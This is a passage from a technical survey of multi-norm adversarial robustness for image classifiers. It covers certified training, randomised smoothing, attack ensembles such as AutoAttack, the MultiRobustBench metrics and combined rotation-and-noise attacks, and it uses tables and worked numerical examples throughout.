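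In the bottom row, the proof fails although the network is robust. The bound pairs h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 0.2, but h₁ is zero only when both inputs are 0.5, and h₂ is then zero too. The true minimum of s is 0.1. In a deep network, each layer can add more of these impossible combinations, and the final bound may be too loose to prove robustness even if no adversarial example exists.

### A regulariser for every norm

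Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, trained the first networks with useful certificates for all Lp norms from L1 to L-infinity. Their method relies on the regions within which a ReLU network is affine. A region ends where the input to some hidden unit crosses zero, and the network's answer changes where two classes have equal scores. Inside one region, both kinds of boundary are flat, so their distance from an image x is easy to compute. For a boundary vᵀx + a = 0, the Lp distance is

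$$\frac{|v^{\top}x + a|}{\|v\|_q}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Let ρ₁ be the L1 distance from a correctly classified image to the nearest boundary of either kind, and ρ∞ the L-infinity distance. No change inside either ball can leave the region or alter the answer. Because the network really is affine there, the convex-hull theorem that E-AT uses only as a conjecture for deep networks now applies exactly. It guarantees robustness in every norm between L1 and L-infinity up to a radius of

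$$r_p \;\ge\; \frac{\rho_1}{(\rho_1/\rho_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^q)^{1/q}} \;\approx\; \rho_1^{1/p}\,\rho_\infty^{\,1-1/p},$$

where α is the fractional part of ρ₁/ρ∞. With ρ₁ = 2 and ρ∞ = 2/255, for example, the guaranteed radius is about 0.32 for L1.5, 0.125 for L2 and 0.031 for L4.

An image close to a region boundary gets almost nothing from this formula. The image in the small example lies exactly on the line where h₂ switches on, so its guaranteed radius would be zero. The regulariser, MMR-Universal, therefore pushes the boundaries away from the training images. For a boundary at L1 distance d₁ and L-infinity distance d∞, it adds the penalty

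$$\lambda_1\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_1}{\gamma_1}\Big)+\lambda_\infty\max\Big(0,\,1-\frac{d_\infty}{\gamma_\infty}\Big).$$

With γ₁ = 2, the penalty is 0.75λ₁ for a boundary at an L1 distance of 0.5 and zero for one farther away than 2. The method averages the penalty over the nearest region boundaries and, separately, over all the decision boundaries, and it never computes an L2 distance.

The published certificates come from two existing verifiers, which can also search beyond the image's own region. Hidden units that can switch on or off within the allowed set loosen the verifiers' bounds, and fewer units can switch when the region's boundaries are far from the image.

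The results are for a small network and small perturbations. The network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and one fully connected layer of 100 units, which makes it far smaller than a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10 the radii are 2 for L1 (a sixth of the usual radius), 0.1 for L2 (a fifth) and 2/255 for L-infinity (a quarter).

### Certified and attack-tested accuracy at equal radii

Croce and Hein ran both attacks and verifiers on the same models, using the same radii and the first 1,000 test images. The table compares the accuracies of MAX and MMR-Universal, in percent, converted from the reported error rates. Clean accuracy is for the full test set. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing.

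| Data | Method | Clean | Union, under attack | Union, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MAX | 99.2 | 95.1 | 0 |
| MNIST | MMR-Universal | 97.0 | 87.6 | 79.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MAX | 85.9 | 70.4 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MMR-Universal | 81.4 | 56.5 | 47.1 |
| German traffic signs | MAX | 91.2 | 54.8 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | MMR-Universal | 84.0 | 48.4 | 47.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAX | 64.6 | 42.9 | 0 |
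| CIFAR-10 | MMR-Universal | 53.0 | 36.2 | 35.4 |

MAX does better under attack on every dataset, but the verifiers couldn't certify robustness over the union of the perturbation balls for any image. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points an attack finds, but it does not ensure that the bounds stay tight elsewhere in those balls.

For MMR-Universal, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are nearly equal on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs. The model with the highest union accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, at 49.2%, was an L-infinity specialist trained with an earlier single-norm regulariser. The verifiers could certify 45.8% of its images against L-infinity changes, but none against the union. MMR-Universal's union accuracy is 13 points lower under the same attacks, and the verifiers fail to certify only another 0.8% of images. Most of the accuracy given up for provability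 on CIFAR-10 is therefore a real loss of robustness rather than a result of weak verifiers.

On MNIST the verifier is the bigger problem, specifically for L1. Attacks and proofs give the same L-infinity accuracy for MMR-Universal, but under L1 the attacks leave 93.6% of images correctly classified and the verifiers can certify only 79.2%. An exact verifier based on integer programming is practical for L-infinity because the shortcuts that speed it up work well for that norm. For L1 and L2, Croce and Hein had to use a looser method.

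Certified robustness also transfers between norms much less well than robustness measured by attacks. One MNIST network trained for L-infinity certificates had 95.6% certified accuracy in that norm. Its accuracy under L1 attacks was 96.4%, but none of its predictions were certified for L1.

### CURE: certified training for several norms

Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the model's loss over all or part of the allowed set, instead of the loss under an attack. In *Towards Universal Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) extended this to several norms with a family of methods called CURE. A revised version appeared as *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2026).

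CURE carries over the two main ideas of Jiang and Singh's RAMP. One becomes bound alignment, which pairs the model's bounds under two norms rather than its outputs under two attacks. Suppose the bounds guarantee that "frog" beats "deer" by at least 1.2 for every allowed L-infinity change, but "deer" could still win by up to 0.3 under L2 changes. The model then has a certificate only for L-infinity. Bound alignment converts each set of score differences into probabilities and penalises the divergence between them, using images already certified in one norm. This pulls the weaker bounds towards those that already give a proof.

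The other idea is to apply RAMP's gradient projection to certified training, mixing in the useful part of natural training (ordinary training on clean images). Certified training tends to reduce clean accuracy a lot, and an image that the model misclassifies even without a perturbation can't count as certified.

Jiang and colleagues' detailed results show union robustness improving by 32.0 percentage points for MNIST, 25.8 for CIFAR-10 and 10.6 for TinyImageNet over a certified L-infinity specialist. The published abstract misreports these gains as levels, describing union robustness as improving "to" those percentages.

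| Data | Radii (L-infinity, L2, L1) | Specialist, union | CURE, union | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3, 1.0, 2.0 | 38.5 | 70.5 | 32.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 0.5, 1.0 | 3.5 | 29.3 | 25.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255, 36/255, 72/255 | 12.9 | 23.5 | 10.6 |

The CIFAR-10 gain is large mainly because the specialist had almost no union robustness to start with. At smaller CIFAR-10 radii, CURE gained less than one point. The L1 limits are also mild. In all three rows the L1 radius is twice the L2 radius, so an L1 perturbation can fall outside the L2 ball only if it changes at least one value by more than a quarter of the L1 radius. The L1 radius here is 1 on CIFAR-10, where 12 is usual, so CURE's 29.3% can't be compared directly with the attack-tested scores of MAX or RAMP. It isn't comparable with MMR-Universal's 35.4% either, since MMR-Universal used much smaller L-infinity and L2 radii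 and an L1 radius twice as large.

CURE also made models more robust to changes they had not been trained on. On CIFAR-10, robustness to geometric transformations rose from 28.1% to 34.9%, and robustness to patches, which alter one small area of the image, rose from zero to 16.0%. The abstract's 6.8% for geometric changes is again the gain in percentage points. Jiang and colleagues credit the geometric result to the variant CURE-Scratch, but CURE-Joint did best in their own figures.

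### Randomised smoothing across norms

Bound propagation becomes harder as networks grow. Randomised smoothing avoids it by treating the network as a black box: it adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. Suppose the correct class wins on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, or uniform between −λ and λ for every value, the certified radii are

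$$r_2 = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_1 = 2\lambda\,(p-\tfrac12),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With p = 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for both kinds of noise, r₂ is 0.64 and r₁ is 0.69. The verifier has to estimate p from a sample, commonly of 100,000 copies, and accepts a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate.

The L1 formula makes the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 12 impractical to certify. Since p can't exceed 1, r₁ can't exceed λ, so a radius of 12 would need noise up to twelve times the full range from black to white. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy with uniform noise falls from 59.4% at an L1 radius of 1 to 29.2% at a radius of 3. The paper lists 76.1% at a radius of 3 for its own method, but that method sends the noise through a linear approximation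 of the network, so the figure probably guarantees less about the network itself.

L-infinity certificates usually come from L2 ones, as *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) explains. In high dimensions, this requires a large L2 radius. An L2 ball needs a radius of 1.74 to contain the CIFAR-10 L-infinity ball of radius 8/255. With 100,000 noisy copies, even an image that the network gets right every time has a certified L2 radius of only about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so σ must be at least 0.46. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that changing the noise can't remove this difficulty. If a method uses only how often each label wins, the largest L-infinity radius it can usefully certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of input values d grows. The limit they proved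 for L1 and L2 doesn't shrink with d.

Uniform noise is best for L1 and Gaussian noise for L2, so *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) certifies each image with both. If the two smoothed classifiers agree, the image gets the larger of their two radii in each norm. If one abstains, the system uses the other's result, and if they disagree, the system abstains.

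One method trains a single network on the sum of two kinds of noise, one of them Gaussian, with a penalty that keeps its predictions consistent across noise samples. On CIFAR-10, at about 60% clean accuracy, its average certified radius was 0.783 for L1 and 0.742 for L2, counting misclassified images as zero. The best earlier method in the same comparison, which used only Gaussian noise, reached 0.734 for both norms. Certifying the new network with Gaussian noise alone gave 0.742 for both, so the second certificate added 0.041 to the L1 radius and nothing to the L2.

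The larger radius has a weaker guarantee, though. Between the smaller and the larger radius, only one of the two classifiers is guaranteed to keep its prediction. If the other's prediction changes, the system abstains, so an attacker might still be able to stop it from answering. Nandi and colleagues also give no L-infinity certificate.

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) certifies robustness in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms using only Gaussian noise. Its method uses both the winning class's probability and how that probability changes around the image, which lets it certify a larger region. The L2 radius barely grows because existing L2 certificates were already close to optimal, but the L1 and L-infinity radii grow considerably. Uniform noise still gave better L1 certificates, but its L2 certificates were poor.

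## How should robustness to many attacks be measured?

Certificates for several norms cover only small networks or small radii, so nearly every union accuracy in this literature comes from running attacks. The score therefore depends on which attacks the evaluator runs, for how long, and at which radii.

### Counting survivors image by image

Union accuracy depends on how much the attacks' successes overlap, so an evaluator has to record the results for each image. Minimum-norm attacks produce a convenient record. They look for the smallest change that makes the model wrong, rather than the most damaging change within a fixed radius. Suppose two such attacks on four images find these L-infinity distances, in units of 1/255.

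| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 11 | 11 |

At a radius of 8/255, three of the four images survive attack A and three survive attack B, so accuracy is 75% under each attack alone. Only images 3 and 4 survive both, so the combined accuracy is 50%. Adding a third attack could lower an entry in the last column but never raise one.

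Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combined attacks in this way on 30 robust models, one norm at a time. An evaluator could use the same records to compute union accuracy over several norms. An image survives if, in every norm, the smallest known change that fools the model is larger than that norm's radius, so the evaluator could try new radii without rerunning any attacks.

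More computation can only lower the estimate of a model's robust accuracy, so a short test is enough to reject a model but not to accept one. Scionis and colleagues compared a model that Maini and colleagues had trained on all three norms with a strong L-infinity specialist. After 4,000 queries per image (forward or backward passes through the network), the jointly trained model already had lower L-infinity accuracy at every radius than the specialist had after 12,000, and another 8,000 queries could not have narrowed the gap.

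### AutoAttack and its L1 version

Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, now the standard suite, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two of its four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other raises a loss based on a ratio of differences between class scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change that ratio, so the second version still works on a model whose extreme confidence flattens the cross-entropy loss. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest successful change. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, which guards against the kind of gradient masking that caused PGD to miss adversarial examples on MNIST.

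AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so the evaluator doesn't have to tune it for each model. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found that robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points.

The attacks run in sequence, each only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed, so testing a robust model takes more computation. In Scionis and colleagues' L-infinity tests, AutoAttack used 192 queries per image on a model with no robustness and nearly 6,700 on one that kept 67.8% accuracy.

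RobustBench ranks models mainly by AutoAttack, with leaderboards for L-infinity and L2. Its maintainers ask that a model be deterministic, have useful gradients and run no optimisation loop while classifying, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder. They also welcome results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. They care about the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure any valid attack has produced.

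An L1 version of AutoAttack followed in March 2021, with Auto-PGD and Square Attack extended to L1. The L1 form of Auto-PGD, L1-APGD, changes only the values with the largest gradients at each step and adjusts its search based on how sparse the perturbation has become. It also accounts for the requirement that every pixel value stay between 0 and 1.

An L1 attack can use more of its allowed perturbation if it projects onto the L1 ball and the valid pixel range together, as L1-APGD does. For example, suppose two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.2, the L1 radius is 0.6, and a step tries to raise both pixels by 0.5. An attack that projects onto the L1 ball first reduces each change to 0.3, then cuts the first to 0.1 because a pixel can't exceed 1. The total change is then only 0.4. L1-APGD makes changes of 0.1 and 0.5, which use the full 0.6.

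### Restarts and larger ensembles

PGD-style attacks can end at different points depending on where they start, so evaluators restart them from random positions and count an image as broken if any run succeeds. Scionis and colleagues used a greedy search to find how best to divide a limited number of queries between attacks and restarts. At each stage, the search adds queries where they most reduce, per query, the gap between the combined result and what the whole pool of attacks can achieve. An addition that narrows the gap by 0.4 points with 200 queries therefore comes before one that narrows it by 0.6 points with 400.

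The attack ensembles were chosen using 17 models and tested on 13 others. Random restarts used most of the queries, taking 8,700 of 12,000 under L-infinity and 9,300 of 12,000 under L1. The extra runs mattered most under L1, where one CIFAR-10 model's measured accuracy fell from 7.0% with 4,000 queries to 4.4% with 12,000. AutoAttack had measured 5.3% for the same model.

At the standard radii, the differences from AutoAttack were mostly small. On the 13 test models, the largest ensembles lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack in L2 and 0.6 more in L1, but were 0.2 points weaker in L-infinity. The exceptions were on ImageNet, where one model's L2 accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. The ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, so they can't replace Square Attack as a check for gradient masking.

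### How the radius changes the ranking

The ranking of models can change with the attack radius. At the usual L2 radius of 0.5, a jointly trained model had 58.9% accuracy and one trained only against L-infinity attacks had 71.1%, but the jointly trained model was more accurate at larger radii. When Scionis and colleagues ranked models with AutoAttack over a range of L2 radii, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

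To avoid choosing a radius, they proposed the Defense Optimality Index. It divides the area under a model's curve of accuracy against radius by the area under the best curve that the whole set of models could jointly produce. The area under such a curve equals the average distance to the nearest known adversarial example, counting misclassified images as zero. If d(x; f) is that distance for image x and model f, the index becomes

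$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\sum_x d(x;f)}{\sum_x \max_g d(x;g)},$$

where g runs over all the models.

The index removes the choice of a radius but still gives more weight to some radii than others. Suppose model A has distances of 2 and 10 on two images, and model B has 5 on both. The best distances are 5 and 10, so A scores 12/15, or 80%, and B scores 10/15, or 67%. Yet B is the better model against an attacker known to have a radius of 4, because it classifies both images correctly and A classifies only one correctly. The index also changes whenever a new model improves on the best distance for some image.

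A good index in one norm does not guarantee a good index in another. On CIFAR-10, the leading L-infinity model scored 87.7% in that norm but 25.5% in L1. The jointly trained model ranked third in L1, with 60.0%, and fifteenth in L-infinity, with 45.6%.

### MultiRobustBench

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, built a leaderboard for a much wider range of attacks. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, which makes 180 attacks and 2,880 evaluations. Besides the three norms, the types are:

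- elastic deformation and two JPEG attacks, which come from Kang and colleagues' work on unforeseen attacks
- ReColor, which shifts colours
- StAdv, which moves pixels by small amounts
- attacks limited by LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look that follows human perception more closely than a norm does

None of the 16 models was trained on all of these attacks, so the leaderboard measures robustness to partly or wholly unfamiliar attacks. This is a harder test than the union of norms that many of the defences were built for.

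Raw accuracies are hard to compare across 180 attacks, because some attacks are much stronger than others. Dai and colleagues divide a model's accuracy under each attack by that of a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. Writing A(f, P) for model f's accuracy under attack P and A*(P) for the specialist's, they define two competitiveness ratios (CR):

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100\times\operatorname*{mean}_{P}\frac{A(f,P)}{A^*(P)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100\times\min_{P}\frac{A(f,P)}{A^*(P)}.$$

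If specialists reach 50% and 40% accuracy under two attacks and a model reaches 45% and 4%, the model's scores are 90 and 10 as percentages of the specialists' accuracy. Its average score is 50 and its worst-case score is 10. Scores can exceed 100 because a larger network may beat the ResNet-18 specialist.

Unlike union accuracy, the worst-case ratio treats each attack separately, so it doesn't reflect that two attacks may succeed on different images. The norm-bounded attacks are also weaker than full AutoAttack, because Dai and colleagues ran only targeted versions of Auto-PGD and FAB, without Square Attack, to save time.

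A second measure, the stability constant, is meant to detect a sudden loss of accuracy when an attack differs slightly from those in training. The strength s(P) of an attack is the error rate of its own specialist. The constant is the largest value of

$$\frac{|A(f,P_1)-A(f,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}$$

over every training attack P₁ and every attack P₂ whose strength is within three percentage points. Suppose the two specialists have error rates of 40% and 42%, and the model's accuracy falls from 60% under the first attack to 20% under the second. The constant is then at least 40/2, or 20. But if the specialists' error rates differed by only 0.02 points, the same fall would give 2,000.

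Such tiny denominators may explain why the leading models' constants range from 1.75 to 5,823. Training on more attacks also adds pairs that could produce a large value. The MultiRobustBench website therefore advises comparing the constant only between defences trained against the same attacks.

### What the leaderboard found

An MNG-AC model trained on three norms with extra data had the best average ratio, 67.76. A model trained only against L2 attacks, with a million synthetic images, came second at 65.44, ahead of the MNG-AC model without extra data, which scored 63.54.

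The highest worst-case ratio was 3.30, so for every model, at least one attack reduced accuracy to less than a thirtieth of a specialist's accuracy under that attack. The three models with the highest worst-case ratios also had the lowest clean accuracy of the 16, about 72%, and ranked fourth to sixth on the average.

Dai and colleagues describe these worst-case results as worse than random guessing. A classifier that answers "frog" for every image classifies 10% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under any attack. Since no specialist's accuracy exceeds 100%, this classifier's worst-case ratio would be at least 10. This useless model would top the worst-case leaderboard, so the ratio means little without clean accuracy.

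Spatial attacks were the hardest. No model averaged more than 38.48 against elastic deformation or 50.35 against StAdv, even when scored relative to specialists.

In separate experiments, Dai and colleagues varied one training choice at a time in models trained against LPIPS attacks:

- ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher ratios and higher clean accuracy than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.
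- Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst case, because robustness to elastic attacks fell while robustness to the others rose.
- A million synthetic images raised the average ratio to 69.14 and left the worst case about the same.

These experiments used weaker attacks in the three norms than the leaderboard does, so 69.14 isn't a record even though it is higher than any score listed there.

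The leaderboard's design has changed little since 2023. The website still describes nine attacks, 20 strengths and one dataset, though it now has a column for computation and lists extra real data separately.

### Two ways to average against specialists

Kang and colleagues' earlier score for unforeseen attacks also compares a model with specialists, but it sums the accuracies over all attack sizes before dividing the model's total by the specialists' total. Dai and colleagues' average competitiveness ratio divides at each size first and then averages the results. The order matters when a model fails only under strong attacks. For example, if specialists reach 80% accuracy at a small size and 10% at a large one, and the model reaches 72% and 1%, Kang and colleagues' method gives 73/90, or about 81%. The average competitiveness ratio is the mean of 90% and 10%, or 50%.

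Both results are valid. The first mostly reflects perturbation sizes at which robustness is achievable, while the second gives equal weight to sizes at which even specialists nearly always fail. At those sizes, a few images can change the ratio a lot. Both methods also overrate a model if the specialists were badly trained.

### Checking Auto-ART's 23.5 points

For ten RobustBench models, *Auto-ART* reports an average drop of 23.5 points from L-infinity accuracy to accuracy in the worst norm, and a gap of 11.2 points between the average and the worst norm. Its abstract, however, describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness. The captions also use 23.5 points for the drop of a single leading model.

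The test behind the 23.5-point figure in *Auto-ART* was weak. The L-infinity accuracies come from RobustBench, and the only L1 attack was EAD, at radii of 1, 3, 5 and 10. *Auto-ART* doesn't state which radius produced the figure, and it gives separate results for each norm for only four of the ten models. It also seems to misidentify one of the ten. It credits a robust accuracy of 71.07% to a 2022 model by Pang and colleagues, but *Initial Query*, a page on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website that reproduces RobustBench's table, lists that result under a 2023 model called Robust Principles.

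Scionis and colleagues' AutoAttack results allow a better estimate of the drop at the usual CIFAR-10 radii. Eleven of their models were trained against L-infinity attacks and kept some robustness to them. These models' accuracy was on average 50.5 points lower under L1 attacks than under L-infinity attacks, with drops ranging from 35 to 58 points. *Auto-ART* is therefore right about the direction of the difference, but the drop at the usual radii is probably about twice as large as it reports.

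Two measures in *Auto-ART* need careful interpretation. *Auto-ART* borrows the name "competitiveness ratio" but divides a model's average accuracy over the norms by the best single-norm accuracy. If that means the model's own best, as it seems to, a model with 10% accuracy in every norm would get a perfect score. The check for gradient masking flags a model when its average gradient is large. On MNIST, the masking came from gradients of zero, which would make that average smaller, so the check could miss it.

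### Which number should decide

Which of two models looks more robust can depend on the summary measure. The table shows Scionis and colleagues' AutoAttack results, in percent, for four CIFAR-10 models at the usual radii. A model's lowest accuracy across the three norms is an upper limit on its union accuracy. The last column is the average of three ratios, one per norm, each equal to the model's accuracy divided by the best accuracy among their 20 models in that norm.

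| Trained against | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Average | Lowest | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 67.8 | 71.1 | 11.3 | 50.1 | 11.3 | 71 |
| L2 | 44.1 | 77.1 | 43.1 | 54.8 | 43.1 | 83 |
| L1 | 35.5 | 62.2 | 52.0 | 49.9 | 35.5 | 78 |
| All three (Maini and colleagues) | 35.5 | 58.9 | 41.3 | 45.2 | 35.5 | 69 |

The model trained only on L-infinity attacks beats the jointly trained model on both averages, although L1 attacks defeat it on nearly nine images in ten. Union accuracy is the better measure for anyone who relies on the model for security, because it counts an image as a failure if any attack succeeds. The model trained only on L2 attacks has the highest accuracy in its weakest norm, but its union accuracy could still be lower than the jointly trained model's if different attacks defeat it on different images.

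An average is the right measure when the attacker doesn't choose freely and the defender knows how often each attack occurs. Dai and colleagues include this case in their framework, with each attack weighted by its frequency. If the frequencies are unknown, a simple average gives more weight to the types of attack that appear more often in the list. MultiRobustBench, for instance, has two JPEG attacks and one colour attack, so JPEG counts twice as much as colour.

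Worst-case measures have the opposite weakness, because one attack that defeats every model pushes all the scores towards zero, and the ranking then shows little about the other attacks. MultiRobustBench's worst-case leaderboard is close to that point, with a top score of 3.30. Averages and ratios remain useful because they can show progress on other attacks even when robustness to the hardest one hasn't improved.

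Dai and colleagues also allow a separate requirement for each attack, such as at least 80% of the specialist's accuracy in L-infinity and 60% in L1. A designer can then specify how much robustness to one attack type to give up for another. A model that meets every requirement may still have low union accuracy, so a security claim also requires counting the images that the model classifies correctly under every attack.

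## Does robustness to each type cover combinations of types?

Union accuracy measures robustness to attacks that each use only one perturbation type, but an attacker could also rotate an image and then add noise to it. How much this helps the attacker depends on how large each perturbation can be. The table shows three possibilities for a model trained to resist L-infinity noise of radius 8/255 and rotations of up to 30 degrees.

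| Attacker | What the attacker can do to one image |
|---|---|
| Union | Add noise of up to 8/255 or rotate by up to 30 degrees |
| Affine | Split one budget, for example noise of up to 4/255 and a rotation of up to 15 degrees |
| Composite | Add noise of up to 8/255 and rotate by up to 30 degrees |

Tramèr and Boneh introduced the affine attacker, who chooses a number β between 0 and 1 for each image. The attacker scales the limit on the first perturbation type by β and the limit on the second by 1 − β, then applies a perturbation of each type. When β is 0 or 1, this is a single-type attack, so the affine attacker is at least as strong as the union attacker. The composite attacker is at least as strong as both.

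### Splitting a budget between two norms

For a linear classifier, splitting a budget between two Lp balls gains nothing. Suppose an image has the label +1 and the classifier answers correctly as long as the score wᵀx + b is positive. A perturbation r lowers the score by −wᵀr. Let m be the largest drop that any single perturbation from either ball can cause. The affine attacker's perturbation has the form βr₁ + (1 − β)r₂, where r₁ and r₂ lie in the full-size balls, so the drop is

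$$-\beta\, w^{\top} r_1 - (1-\beta)\, w^{\top} r_2 \;\le\; \beta m + (1-\beta) m = m.$$

For instance, if L-infinity noise can lower the score by 3 and L1 noise by 2, an even split lowers it by 2.5. A composite attacker using both at full strength could lower it by 5, so the result doesn't extend to such attacks.

This is Claim 3 in Tramèr and Boneh's paper, and the proof also covers any model that is linear within the two balls around each data point. The affine attacker's perturbations fill the convex hull of the two balls, so E-AT relies on the same fact when it leaves L2 perturbations out of training.

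Non-linear models can lose the protection. Tramèr and Boneh's non-linear classifier for the toy task resists L-infinity and L1 noise fairly well separately, but the affine attacker can reduce any classifier to chance at the same radii (1.5η and 3). The attacker can use a third of the L1 budget to move the strong feature from 1 or −1 to 0, and two thirds of the L-infinity budget to move the mean of every weak feature to 0, which makes inputs with opposite labels indistinguishable.

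### Splitting a budget between noise and rotation

Rotations and shifts behave differently because the damage they do isn't necessarily proportional to their size. In the toy task, they swap the strong feature with the feature in one of N nearby positions. Swapping with the nearest position may do as much harm as any other swap, while using very little of the budget.

Suppose N is 49 and an image has a score of 1.1. The strongest allowed noise lowers the score by 1, and so does the best swap, which here is with the nearest position, so neither attack alone can make the score negative. An affine attacker needs only 2/49 of the movement budget for the swap and can also use 47/49 of the noise budget. Together the two changes lower the score by about 1.96, to −0.86.

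The proof of Theorem 4 uses this construction to show that the affine attacker causes strictly more errors than the union attacker. The theorem applies to linear classifiers on the toy task that give every feature a positive weight and the strong feature the largest weight, when N is greater than 2. It doesn't give the size of the difference, because the proof only needs some inputs of this kind to exist.

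Tramèr and Boneh then attacked the networks they had trained with MAX. To combine noise with rotation, they drew random rotations of up to 30β degrees and shifts of up to 3β pixels, attacked each resulting image with L-infinity noise of 1 − β times the usual radius, and kept the worst result. To combine the two norms, they updated the L-infinity and L1 perturbations in turn. The figures are accuracies in percent.

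| Data and attacks | Union | Affine |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity and spatial | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and spatial | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

On MNIST, the error rate more than doubles, from 16.2% to 37.4%. The drop for the two norms is much smaller, and Tramèr and Boneh see it as consistent with Claim 3, since networks are often close to linear near the data. The remaining three points could come from the network's non-linearity or from running more attacks on each image. Tramèr and Boneh left out the three norms on MNIST because gradient masking would have made the result hard to interpret.

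### Full-strength noise on a rotated image

Rowe and colleagues object that the affine attacker is unreasonably weak. A person can't tell a rotated image from the same rotated image with faint noise, so a robust classifier should resist as much noise on the rotated image as on the original. This argument is stronger for rotation combined with noise than for two kinds of noise, which add up to more noise.

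They proved that, on nearly the same toy task, no linear classifier can be right more than half the time against the composite attacker. This attacker can add L-infinity noise of radius 2η and move the strong feature to any of d/8 positions, where d is the number of features. Because the attacker can choose the position with the least weight, the best classifier weights all the reachable positions equally. The noise then makes the weak features in those positions favor the wrong label. With 10,000 features and η = 0.02, the strong feature adds about 1 to the classifier's sum, while the roughly 1,250 weak features contribute about −25 on average.

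We can learn little from the theorem about how much combining the types strengthens the attack. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem on noise and swaps shows that, at the same noise radius, any classifier's average accuracy is already near 50% when N is large, even if the attacker uses one type at a time. (Their theorem assumes a normally distributed strong feature, which Rowe and colleagues don't.) Rowe and colleagues also give the attacker a generous reach. On a 32-by-32 grid, d/8 is 128 positions, while shifts of up to 3 pixels reach 49.

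Rowe and colleagues trained WideResNet-34-10 networks on CIFAR-10 using the TRADES loss, an L-infinity radius of 0.031, rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Their composite attack tried 300 combinations of rotation and shift, kept the one with the highest loss and then ran Adaptive AutoAttack, a strong L-infinity attack, on the result. The accuracies are in percent.

| Trained against | Clean | L-infinity | Spatial | Union | Composite |
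|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 84.9 | 53.0 | 18.5 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| Spatial | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Worst of the two (MAX) | 84.7 | 50.7 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
| Composite | 82.8 | 39.8 | 68.0 | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| One of the three at random | 83.7 | 49.5 | 76.0 | 49.2 | 35.3 |

The MAX model was trained on noisy images and on rotated images, but never on images that were both noisy and rotated. Its accuracy falls from 49.9% under the union attack to 14.3% under the composite attack. On MNIST, accuracy falls from 91.3% to 44.5%. The true composite accuracies may be even lower, because the rotation with the highest loss isn't necessarily the one that leaves the image most vulnerable to noise.

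These losses are much larger than those in the affine tests, where CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by less than ten points. The two results aren't directly comparable because the networks and training losses differ, and Rowe and colleagues used about twice the noise radius. The affine attacker also has to reduce the noise as it increases the rotation, which the composite attacker doesn't. A test with split budgets can therefore make a union-trained model look much safer than it is.

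TRADES-All, in the last row of the table, randomly chooses L-infinity noise, a spatial change or a combination of the two for each training image. Its composite accuracy is 21 points higher than MAX's, while its clean accuracy is only about one point lower and its union accuracy less than one point lower. It also trains faster, taking about 30 hours on one GPU compared with nearly 50 for MAX, because it doesn't run both kinds of attack on every image.

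It is less clear that random choice beats training on combinations alone. On CIFAR-10, Rowe and colleagues tried two settings of the TRADES weight on robustness, and TRADES-All led at both. On MNIST, it led by 3.5 points at a weight of 6 but trailed by 0.6 at a weight of 3 and by 6.1 at a weight of 1. They trained all the models from a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

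### Searching over six changes and their order

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) combined up to six perturbations in one attack. Five are semantic perturbations, which alter the whole image in a way that looks natural to people. The attacker can shift the hue to any point on the colour wheel, multiply saturation and contrast by 0.7 to 1.3, raise or lower brightness by up to 0.2, and rotate the image by up to 10 degrees. The sixth is L-infinity noise at the usual radii.

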